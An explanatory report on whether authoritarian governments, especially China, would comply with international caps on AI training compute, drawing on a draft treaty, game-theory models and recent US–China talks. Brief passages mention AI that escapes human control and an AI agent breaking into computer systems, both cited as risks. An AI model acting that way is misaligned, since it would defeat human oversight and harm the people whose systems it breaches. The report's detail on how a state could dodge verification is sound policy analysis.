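# Would authoritarian governments comply with international limits on AI compute?

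## What a compute limit would require of a government

An international limit on AI compute would be an agreement between states to cap, or at least monitor, the processing power ("compute") used to build advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed such limits, modeled on nuclear arms control, because they expect catastrophe from AI that escapes human control or that arms one state against the rest. People have always doubted whether a government that answers to no voters and no free press would keep its word on arms control, and the same doubt applies to compute. China matters most here because it is an autocracy, a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and because Chinese and American companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. No state has signed a compute limit, so any answer has to come from theory, the record of older treaties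 and technical estimates of what a cheating state could hide.

### Why chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers find good values for them through a training run, which performs an enormous amount of arithmetic on text, images and other data. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it takes more arithmetic. Training and inference can run on the same specialised chips, which makes inspectors' work much harder.

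Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure stocks of them in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work together on one job.

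A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single H100 chip about 64 years at half its peak speed. A thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took around four times as much compute as such a run and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B around five times, though neither was the largest model of its day.

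So a developer who wants to train a model of this class in a reasonable time needs a great many chips, which are hard to overlook. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Thousands of them draw megawatts of electricity and need a building with cooling to match. Very few firms can make these chips, so outsiders can start counting there. None of this is true of the other main ingredient of AI progress, better algorithms, which a researcher can carry on a memory stick or remember.

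The main weakness of a limit on compute alone is that, as algorithms improve, a fixed limit would become less effective even if everyone complied with the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would do what 10²⁴ does today. To have the same effect, a ceiling that once restricted only large companies would then have to restrict small ones too. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

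### From a declaration to a halt

Possible agreements differ mostly in how much a government would have to give up. The least demanding would have each government declare large training runs before they start, including their size and location. Governments would give up some secrecy but no capability. Each would need to know what its own companies are doing, which requires a reporting law and officials who can detect false reports.

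A cap on the size of training runs or clusters requires more, because the government must stop projects that its own firms or army want to pursue. A halt would require it to end the training of more capable models and gather its chips in sites that foreign inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving to the heavier steps later, because, they argue, arms control has historically grown this way.

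The full draft agreement would halt AI training above a compute limit and allow only a little training below it. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the initial members of its governing council. A technical body would authorise and monitor the training that is still allowed.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
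| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring; only techniques on an approved list |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

The lower limit for existing models prevents a developer from taking a powerful model from before the agreement and improving it in steps that each stay under the main limit. The draft counts any training of an older model as "post-training", the field's term for training that follows a model's initial training, and limits it to a tenth of the compute allowed under the main limit.

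The cluster rule is meant to make the training rules enforceable. Scher and colleagues argue that a forbidden run on a cluster below the limit would be impractically slow. This holds for the main ban, since sixteen H100s at half speed would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same chips would pass the post-training ceiling in about five months and the threshold for approval in about two weeks. A government that wanted its developers to obey these lower limits would have to police them itself, because the treaty's monitors would have no authority over clusters that small.

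Besides keeping to the thresholds, a signatory would have to use its police and intelligence services to help find the chips already in the country. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those chips, because remote methods of checking are immature. The government would have to forbid some research into AI algorithms and accept checks on the people able to do it, who, according to the draft, number in the thousands or tens of thousands. It would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against states outside the agreement. These obligations might last for decades.

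Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their text is still useful because it specifies what Chinese officials would have to do to comply. A secretive state would find some of these requirements, such as foreign inspectors in data centres and interviews with scientists, much harder to accept than others.

### Four ways of not complying

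People who doubt that autocracies would comply may be thinking of any of four acts, and a government prone to one might not be prone to the others.

A government could refuse to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so they built their bombs without violating it. The MIRI draft is meant to deter governments from staying out. It would allow only parties to own or operate the chips that could lead to superintelligence, and parties would enforce the rule with export controls and, if those failed, with sanctions or active disruption.

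A government could sign an agreement and cheat in secret, by training a model in a hidden data centre or misusing a declared one. Most verification measures are meant to catch this kind of cheating. It is also the main worry about autocracies, because a state without a free press or an independent legislature has fewer people who might expose it.

A government could also keep to the letter of the agreement while defeating its purpose. Many of the draft's detailed definitions are meant to prevent this. Chips perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision, so a developer could understate the size of a run by converting its operations into a unit that gives a lower count. The draft therefore counts operations in two ways and uses the higher figure. It applies the sixteen-chip limit to memory as well as speed. Chips in separate buildings still count as one cluster if the links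 between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. A determined lawyer would attack the last condition, because outsiders can measure a cable's capacity more easily than they can establish what two distant clusters are computing together.

The draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the other parties need not argue about intentions. It cannot settle in advance how to deal with a new kind of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty covering only machine learning might push researchers towards methods outside the definition, and that their own broader definition may be too broad, since it could include a spellchecker.

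Finally, a government could leave the agreement. North Korea joined the NPT, withdrew and became a nuclear power. Better detection would not stop a state that withdraws from a compute agreement, or stays in and violates it openly, because that state isn't hiding anything. The risk then depends on how quickly it could reach breakout, the point at which the others can no longer reverse its gains. The MIRI draft is fairly permissive here. It leaves the chips in existence, most of them presumably on the territory of the state that owns them, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Scher and colleagues consider decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep today's AI services running and say they are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce would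 suffice. They don't estimate how long a defector would need to reach breakout with its chips intact.

A government's ability to keep secrets matters mainly for covert cheating. Democracies can openly refuse or leave treaties just as other governments can. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late November 2026

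The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about limiting compute. At talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each side alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Later that week, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*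 that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Even this modest arrangement requires some of the same domestic reporting as a compute declaration would. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The experts VOA consulted did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance.

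On 10 November Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue: evaluating advanced models before release, human control, and the direct channel for incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that a human must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor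 it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting was not the promised round of the dialogue. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on what the talks should cover next, still described that round as set for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an announcement of the talks on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed them for the 27th. It was published before that date, so it doesn't show that the talks took place.

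Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel requires anyone to count chips, declare a training run or keep one below a given size. The only new measure that autumn to address Chinese compute was unilateral. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Export controls can reduce the compute available to China, but Beijing has made no commitments under them, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit it had accepted.

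It is also unclear whether the US government would offer such a limit. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios was ruling out agreements like MIRI's, with a joint council and foreign inspectors. For now, the US government looks at least as likely as the Chinese government to refuse to sign.

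## The calculation a government faces: comply or cheat

If the United States and China signed a compute limit, each would have to keep deciding whether to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which factors would affect that decision. Nobody has measured the payoffs for a real government, so game theory can't predict the outcome, and the values below are only illustrative.

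### A game that repeats every year

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit AI compute. Each year that both comply, each gets a benefit, c. A government that cheats undetected gets a larger benefit, t, because it advances while its rival holds back. Once the rival detects the cheating, the agreement collapses, and each government then gets r a year, the value of an open race. If c is larger than r, this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each government would gain by cheating on a rival that complies, but both prefer the agreement to a race.

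The calculation also depends on p, the chance in any year that the rival detects the cheating, and on the discount factor d, the weight a government gives to next year relative to this one. At d = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same benefit now.

Complying for good is worth c + dc + d²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). Let V be the value of cheating every year until the rival notices. The cheat collects t this year. With probability 1 − p the rival notices nothing, and the cheat begins next year in the same position, worth V. With probability p it begins next year in a permanent race, worth r/(1 − d). So:

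V = t + d[(1 − p)V + pr/(1 − d)]

Solving for V, and asking when complying is worth at least as much, gives the condition for compliance:

p ≥ (1 − d)(t − c) / (d(c − r))

The top of the fraction grows with the extra gain from a year of cheating, and the bottom grows with the yearly loss after a collapse. The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat only once.

With d = 0.9, c = 3, t = 5 and r = 1, complying is at least as good as cheating if p, the yearly chance of detection, is about 0.11 or higher. At that threshold, a cheating government would go undetected for nine years on average, but cheating and complying would both be worth 30. Weak monitoring is enough here because the loss of the agreement is permanent. The threshold depends on how patient the government is and how much it values the agreement. At d = 0.5, which might describe a leader who expects to lose power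 soon, only certain detection would deter cheating. If d stayed at 0.9 but an open race were worth 2.5 a year instead of 1, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 0.11 to 0.44.

### When one success is enough

In the repeated game, the rival can always respond to cheating. Whenever it discovers the cheating, it resumes racing, and the government that cheated loses the benefits of the agreement from then on. A lead in advanced AI might take away the rival's ability to respond. If a government reaches that point, called breakout, through a covert project, it is too late for the rival to resume the race, so the government only has to keep the project hidden until then.

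Suppose the project needs T years. It stays hidden throughout with probability q = (1 − p)^T. Success is worth B more than continued compliance, while discovery along the way leaves the government worse off than compliance by L. Leaving discounting aside, the average result of trying is qB − (1 − q)L. Complying is at least as good when that is zero or less, which means:

q ≤ L/(B + L)

| Years needed (T) | Gain from success (B) | Loss on discovery (L) | Yearly chance of detection needed (p) |
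|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.21 |

If the prize is five times as large, the probability of detection needed to deter a three-year project roughly doubles, and monitors have to be almost certain to find a one-year project. A penalty as large as the prize lowers the requirement for a three-year project back to 0.21, but a government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance may not think any penalty could be that large.

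Whether B is that large is disputed, and there is little evidence on p and L. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders could detect sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it does not specify what should happen after a detection.

The formula does show what a treaty's designers should aim for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, examines which agreement would least increase a party's chance of winning the race if it defected first. If the parties could check compliance almost in real time, a defector would have to complete its decisive step very quickly, perhaps within hours. Late detection is worth much less. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a system that finds a forbidden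 run after the developer has trained and copied the model informs the other parties without giving them any warning.

### Deterring a breakout is not the same as preventing it

The closest published model is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. It studies a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and its deterrence test amounts to the inequality above. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful breakout 3.2. B, the gain from a breakout over restraint, is therefore 0.7, and L, the loss from restraint giving way to a race, is 1.5. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, and a 32% chance of detection in that time is enough to deter it.

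Deterrence requires much less monitoring than people usually have in mind when they call an agreement verifiable. If the follower cheated anyway, out of misjudgement or recklessness, it would succeed about two times in three. A leader might want better odds. Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce per month while someone is cheating. Deterrence takes 0.032. By his formula, holding the success rate of a breakout to 10% would take 0.19, six times as much. In his example, neither country would pay for more than 0.056, which is enough for deterrence but far short of 0.19, because beyond that point the cost of monitoring makes the agreement worth less to it than the race.

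The time available to respond also shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed. The response time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In his example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If those costs were halved, it would last 31.8 months, and if they were doubled, it would never start. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. In his equations, the response time shrinks because compute grows, so a treaty that also froze the parties' stocks of chips would stop the decline.

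A follower is harder to deter from cheating when it has nearly as much compute as the leader. If it has equal compute but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could not begin an agreement. So if China closed the gap in chips, it might be harder to hold to equal terms, even as its claim to them grew stronger.

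These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the national payoffs himself and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival or strategic control. He also counts a temporary lead as decisive, even though in his simulation a paused leader overtaken by a follower that cheats from the start still reaches the final milestone first after restarting.

### Do governments calculate at all?

All this assumes that governments weigh gains against losses. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that they usually do. Officials have little time, and following a rule takes less effort than working out each time whether breaking it would be worthwhile. No state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and the negotiations partly shape what officials take those interests to be. Officials also feel some obligation to obey the law. On this view, deliberate violations are rare.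 Most breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time.

Chayes and Chayes take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply with their international obligations, and concede that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

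A government could easily breach a compute limit by accident, because companies own most AI chips. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so a government can obey a test ban by restraining itself. A compute limit is more like a pollution treaty, where the state has to control what others do. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Rich states fail too, as when Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from American and West German firms despite both governments' export controls. A ministry could sincerely support a compute limit and still overlook a company's cluster, or read the rule on linked clusters differently from the inspectors.

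A government couldn't build a secret data centre with thousands of chips by accident. Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but their account explains late declarations and small overruns much better than it explains a covert project that could bring a decisive lead.

Innocent breaches still affect the calculation because they cause false alarms, and a government has less reason to protect an agreement that may collapse anyway. In the repeated game, if the agreement has a one-in-twenty chance each year of collapsing over an unintended violation, complying is worth about 24 instead of 30, and the chance of detecting real cheating has to rise from 0.11 to 0.21 to deter it.

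That is a good argument for the remedy Chayes and Chayes prefer, in which the parties ask for an explanation, offer help and clear up ambiguities until a deliberate violator has no excuses left. But this process can be too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the Krasnoyarsk radar for years, and an AI project that needed only one year could finish during the consultations. Chayes and Chayes also expect treaties to survive considerable non-compliance, since most members go on complying when a few do not. They add that a flagrant breach by a major party could bring a treaty down, and in an agreement led by two powers, a breach by either could have that effect.

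### Easy treaties and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally keep their treaties, but argue that this is because states tend to sign treaties they can keep without much enforcement. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no increase after rehearsals are cut. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, unaware that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

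A government's incentive to cheat depends on the treaty's depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37%.

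The history of arms control gives them some support. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The treaties that made deep cuts, on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, are harder for them to explain. They suspect the cuts were smaller than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was collapsing.

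A treaty would be shallow if it only required states to declare large training runs, or if it set a cap above anything companies plan for the next few years. China and the United States might comply with such a treaty perfectly, but that would be poor evidence of whether they would comply with a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, which would require both to give up something they badly want.

A deep AI agreement could be different if governments believed that a race would probably end in catastrophe, because r, the value of the race, would then fall as well. Suppose cheating is worth 13 a year instead of 5, but the race is worth −7 instead of 1. The chance of detection needed is still 0.11, because the value of the race has fallen by as much as the value of cheating has risen. Frightened governments might agree on a lower ceiling, and going slightly above it would probably still be fairly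 safe and bring an advantage. But a project large enough to be decisive would have to go further, into the region that the government itself considers dangerous.

Both schools cite one of the best-documented successes, the control of oil pollution from tankers, as support for their view. For more than twenty years treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where nobody could check, and crews widely ignored the limits. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that officials could detain a ship without them, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

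The same switch is possible with compute. Rules about where chips may be, like the draft's rule on clusters, are easier to check than rules about what the chips have calculated. The tanker case suggests that such a rule would also need a penalty that officials can apply at once, but nobody can detain a state as a port detains a ship. Leaders may not want strong penalties either. Downs and colleagues argue that governments deliberately keep trade penalties low enough that they can break the rules themselves when domestic pressure is high. Two governments that both wanted to keep the option of a sudden AI programme would have the same reason to leave the penalties vague.

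### A long future makes for hard bargaining

Governments have to agree on a compute limit before any of them can cheat on it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation as two linked phases. Governments first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. Earlier theorists had stressed that a long future helps cooperation, since a government that cares about later years has more to lose if the deal collapses. Fearon agrees that a long future helps enforcement, but adds that it can make agreement harder to reach, because governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades.

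Suppose that one version of a compute limit is worth 3.5 a year to Beijing, another 2.5, and a race 1. If Beijing refuses the worse version for a year, it loses 1.5. At d = 0.9, the difference between the two versions adds up to 10, or 9 if the better version starts a year later. If Beijing could still accept the worse version after that year, holding out is worthwhile whenever the chance that Washington gives way during the year is above one in six. At d = 0.5, the difference adds up to only 2, or 1 after a year's delay, so Beijing would have no reason to hold out. But at that value of d, with the payoffs used earlier, only certain detection would have enforced the agreement. The patience that could lead a government to keep a deal may therefore also make the deal harder to reach.

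Governments would probably disagree over whether to freeze existing stocks of chips, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or set an equal ceiling, which would remove it. An agreement that expired after a few years would lower the stakes and make signing easier, but a fixed end date weakens enforcement because a government has little to lose by cheating near the end.

There may also be no terms that both governments would accept. Daley argues that both could want advance warning of each other's large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. If the leader expected its lead to become permanent, it would have no reason to give its rival that warning and would refuse to sign, whatever its form of government.

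### Fear that the other side will cheat first

Both formulas assume that the rival is complying. A government can't be sure of that, and it may cheat because it expects its rival to cheat, even if it has no hope of dominating anyone.

Under Gan's payoffs, if monitors have a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time, a government does better by complying as long as it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below two in three. Gan gives a value of 0.6 to a country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out. If its rival complies, a government gets 2.5 by complying and 2.1 on average by cheating. If its rival cheats, it gets 0.8 on average by complying and 1.0 by cheating.

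That is a comfortable margin, but it assumes that defeat would be only mildly bad. If falling behind were worth −3 instead of 0.6, because the loser would be at the winner's mercy, a one-in-six suspicion that the rival was cheating would be enough to make cheating the better choice. And if the chance of detection were only 32%, which is just enough to deter a government that trusts its rival, any suspicion would make cheating the better choice.

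In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to support cooperation, because each side will cheat if it expects the other to. An honest government would want inspections for its own protection, because they let it prove that it is honest. A government that keeps much of its public life secret for unrelated reasons would find this harder, and its secrecy could lead a more open rival to cheat first.

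### Divided governments and wrong guesses

In these models, a government is a single decision-maker, but a real government includes people who want the treaty to fail. An army or ministry that ran a covert AI project would gain money and status from it, and might bear little of the loss if the project were discovered. Internal divisions can also favour compliance. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Reagan administration, which wanted missile defences in space, set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, so Moscow had little way of knowing that they worked.

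Most of the detail in their account of treaty-making comes from the United States. They believe the Soviet process was broadly similar, but with stricter barriers between departments. Such barriers could matter a great deal for a compute limit, because diplomats and regulators might sincerely report full compliance if nobody had told them about a secret project that broke it.

Governments can also misjudge the chance of detection and the danger of AI. A government is deterred by the chance of detection it believes it faces, so a secret detection method may catch a covert project but won't discourage one. Beliefs about the danger of AI matter just as much. Gan reruns his game with the risks from a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader in the AI race discovered a breakout early in the pause, it would then rather keep waiting than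 resume the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. With a risk of 25%, the threat is credible from the first day, but the agreement prevents less harm, and at the baseline cost of monitoring it is worth keeping for only a few days.

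## What a lead in AI is worth to a government that signs

How much a government expects to gain by cheating on a compute limit depends on what it thinks a lead in AI is worth. Some people expect a lead of a few months to turn into a permanent monopoly of power, because the leader could use its AI systems to build better ones faster than anyone else. Others expect leads to stay short, because rivals copy whatever works. A government that expected a monopoly would accept large risks for a covert project. It would have less reason to cheat if it expected rivals to catch up, because it would be risking the whole agreement for a few months of better software.

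### Monopoly or head start

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

Fearon doubts that AGI would bring military dominance. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country that can still destroy some of the leader's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the leader's drones are. To remove that danger, the leader would have to disable its rival's nuclear weapons in a single attempt that it could never test under real conditions. The rival could disconnect its command systems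 from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories and thousands of smaller decisions before an army could use it.

China has nuclear weapons, so if Fearon is right, an American lead in AI would not let the United States conquer it or coerce it over vital interests, and a Chinese lead would not let China conquer the United States. Each government would therefore gain less by cheating on compute limits and risk less if the other cheated. But his argument is mostly about conquest and coercion over vital interests. The country ahead in AI might still win export markets or break into its rival's computer networks. Fearon also takes no position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. And his argument matters only if political leaders believe it, since, as Karl Mueller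 points out in the same collection, stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AI, whether or not they are right.

### How far China trails

Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

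Most measurements from 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Chinese companies make the leading open models in several of these tests, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the GLM series from the Beijing company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures their hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek's model and compared American and Chinese models across five fields (CAISI 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the latest measurement.

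| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates from May differ by a factor of two, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. The gap also varied between AISI's own tests. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so on its tests the Chinese models are catching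 up. But it warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

A lead in AI can look much smaller when measured in test scores than in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes as near parity.

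In three years Chinese companies have neither overtaken the leaders nor fallen far behind. That fits the view that leads are short, but it can't refute the monopoly view, which is about a later period when AI systems do most AI research. The gap may also be wider than it looks, because these comparisons cover only released models and American companies may have better ones they have not released.

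China's speed in catching up also depends partly on having American models to learn from. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that several Chinese companies have trained their models on large numbers of outputs from American ones, a practice called distillation (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He added that distillation helps only up to a point and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations. If both countries paused and China cheated, its developers could use distillation to approach the best American models, but they would have to surpass them through their own research.

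### Who gives up more

China has a reason to refuse a limit that preserves the American lead, and the United States has a reason to refuse one that removes it. The sharpest dispute over this is about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario whose "Plan A" is a deal between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Each government would place nearly all its chips in sites that the other could audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in such sites, and China could be similarly confident about American chips.

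Plan A would also give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring wouldn't help if one side found the division of benefits unacceptable. Friedman also notes that *AI 2040* gives Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

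Suppose each government cares only about its share of future influence, and a race ends in a catastrophe that destroys everything with probability k. If Washington expects a share w after a race that both survive, racing is worth (1 − k)w to it, and it will refuse any safe deal that offers less. Beijing does the same sum with its own expected share, v. The shares in a deal cannot add up to more than 1, so acceptable terms exist only if:

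(1 − k)(w + v) ≤ 1

If both governments expect the same result from the race, such as 80% for the United States and 20% for China, the shares add up to 100% and any risk of catastrophe leaves room for a deal. That deal would favor the United States, but China would still do better than in the race. If Washington instead expects 80% and Beijing expects 40%, then with a 10% risk of catastrophe they would together demand 108% of what there is to share. No terms would suit both unless they put the risk at about 17% or more.

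On this reasoning, a deal is possible even in an unequal race, but it can fail if both sides are optimistic about their chances. China shows signs of such optimism. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, describes China as a rising and confident power that leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Its author doubts that trailing in AI for a few years would persuade Beijing to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

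One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that Beijing would want the deal would be much weaker. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind generally does. This reasoning works if the leader notices that its lead is shrinking, but if both governments expect to win, neither thinks it is falling behind.

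The calculation also assumes that both sides keep to the agreed division. A deal that let China catch up would make it stronger, and it might then demand new terms. Washington would have to judge the agreement by what it expected Beijing to do ten years later, and Beijing would have the same worry about future American presidents.

Plan A tries to solve this by making each side's data centres vulnerable to the other. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that either government could destroy its rival's compute but would lose its own in return. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain from mutual destruction, and Beijing might not want to give an erratic American president such power. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but there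 is no comparably clear sign that a rival's AI has become dangerous. According to the reply, even a loosely organised deal, with governments settling disputes case by case, would be a significant improvement on no deal.

Friedman would start smaller, with advance notifications, limited inspections of civilian clusters and concessions that either side could reverse. Neither government would then have to bet on who will be ahead in 2040, but each step would restrict very little.

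### What Chinese leaders ask for

In public, Xi calls for more regulation of AI than Trump does. At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they took similar positions in November.

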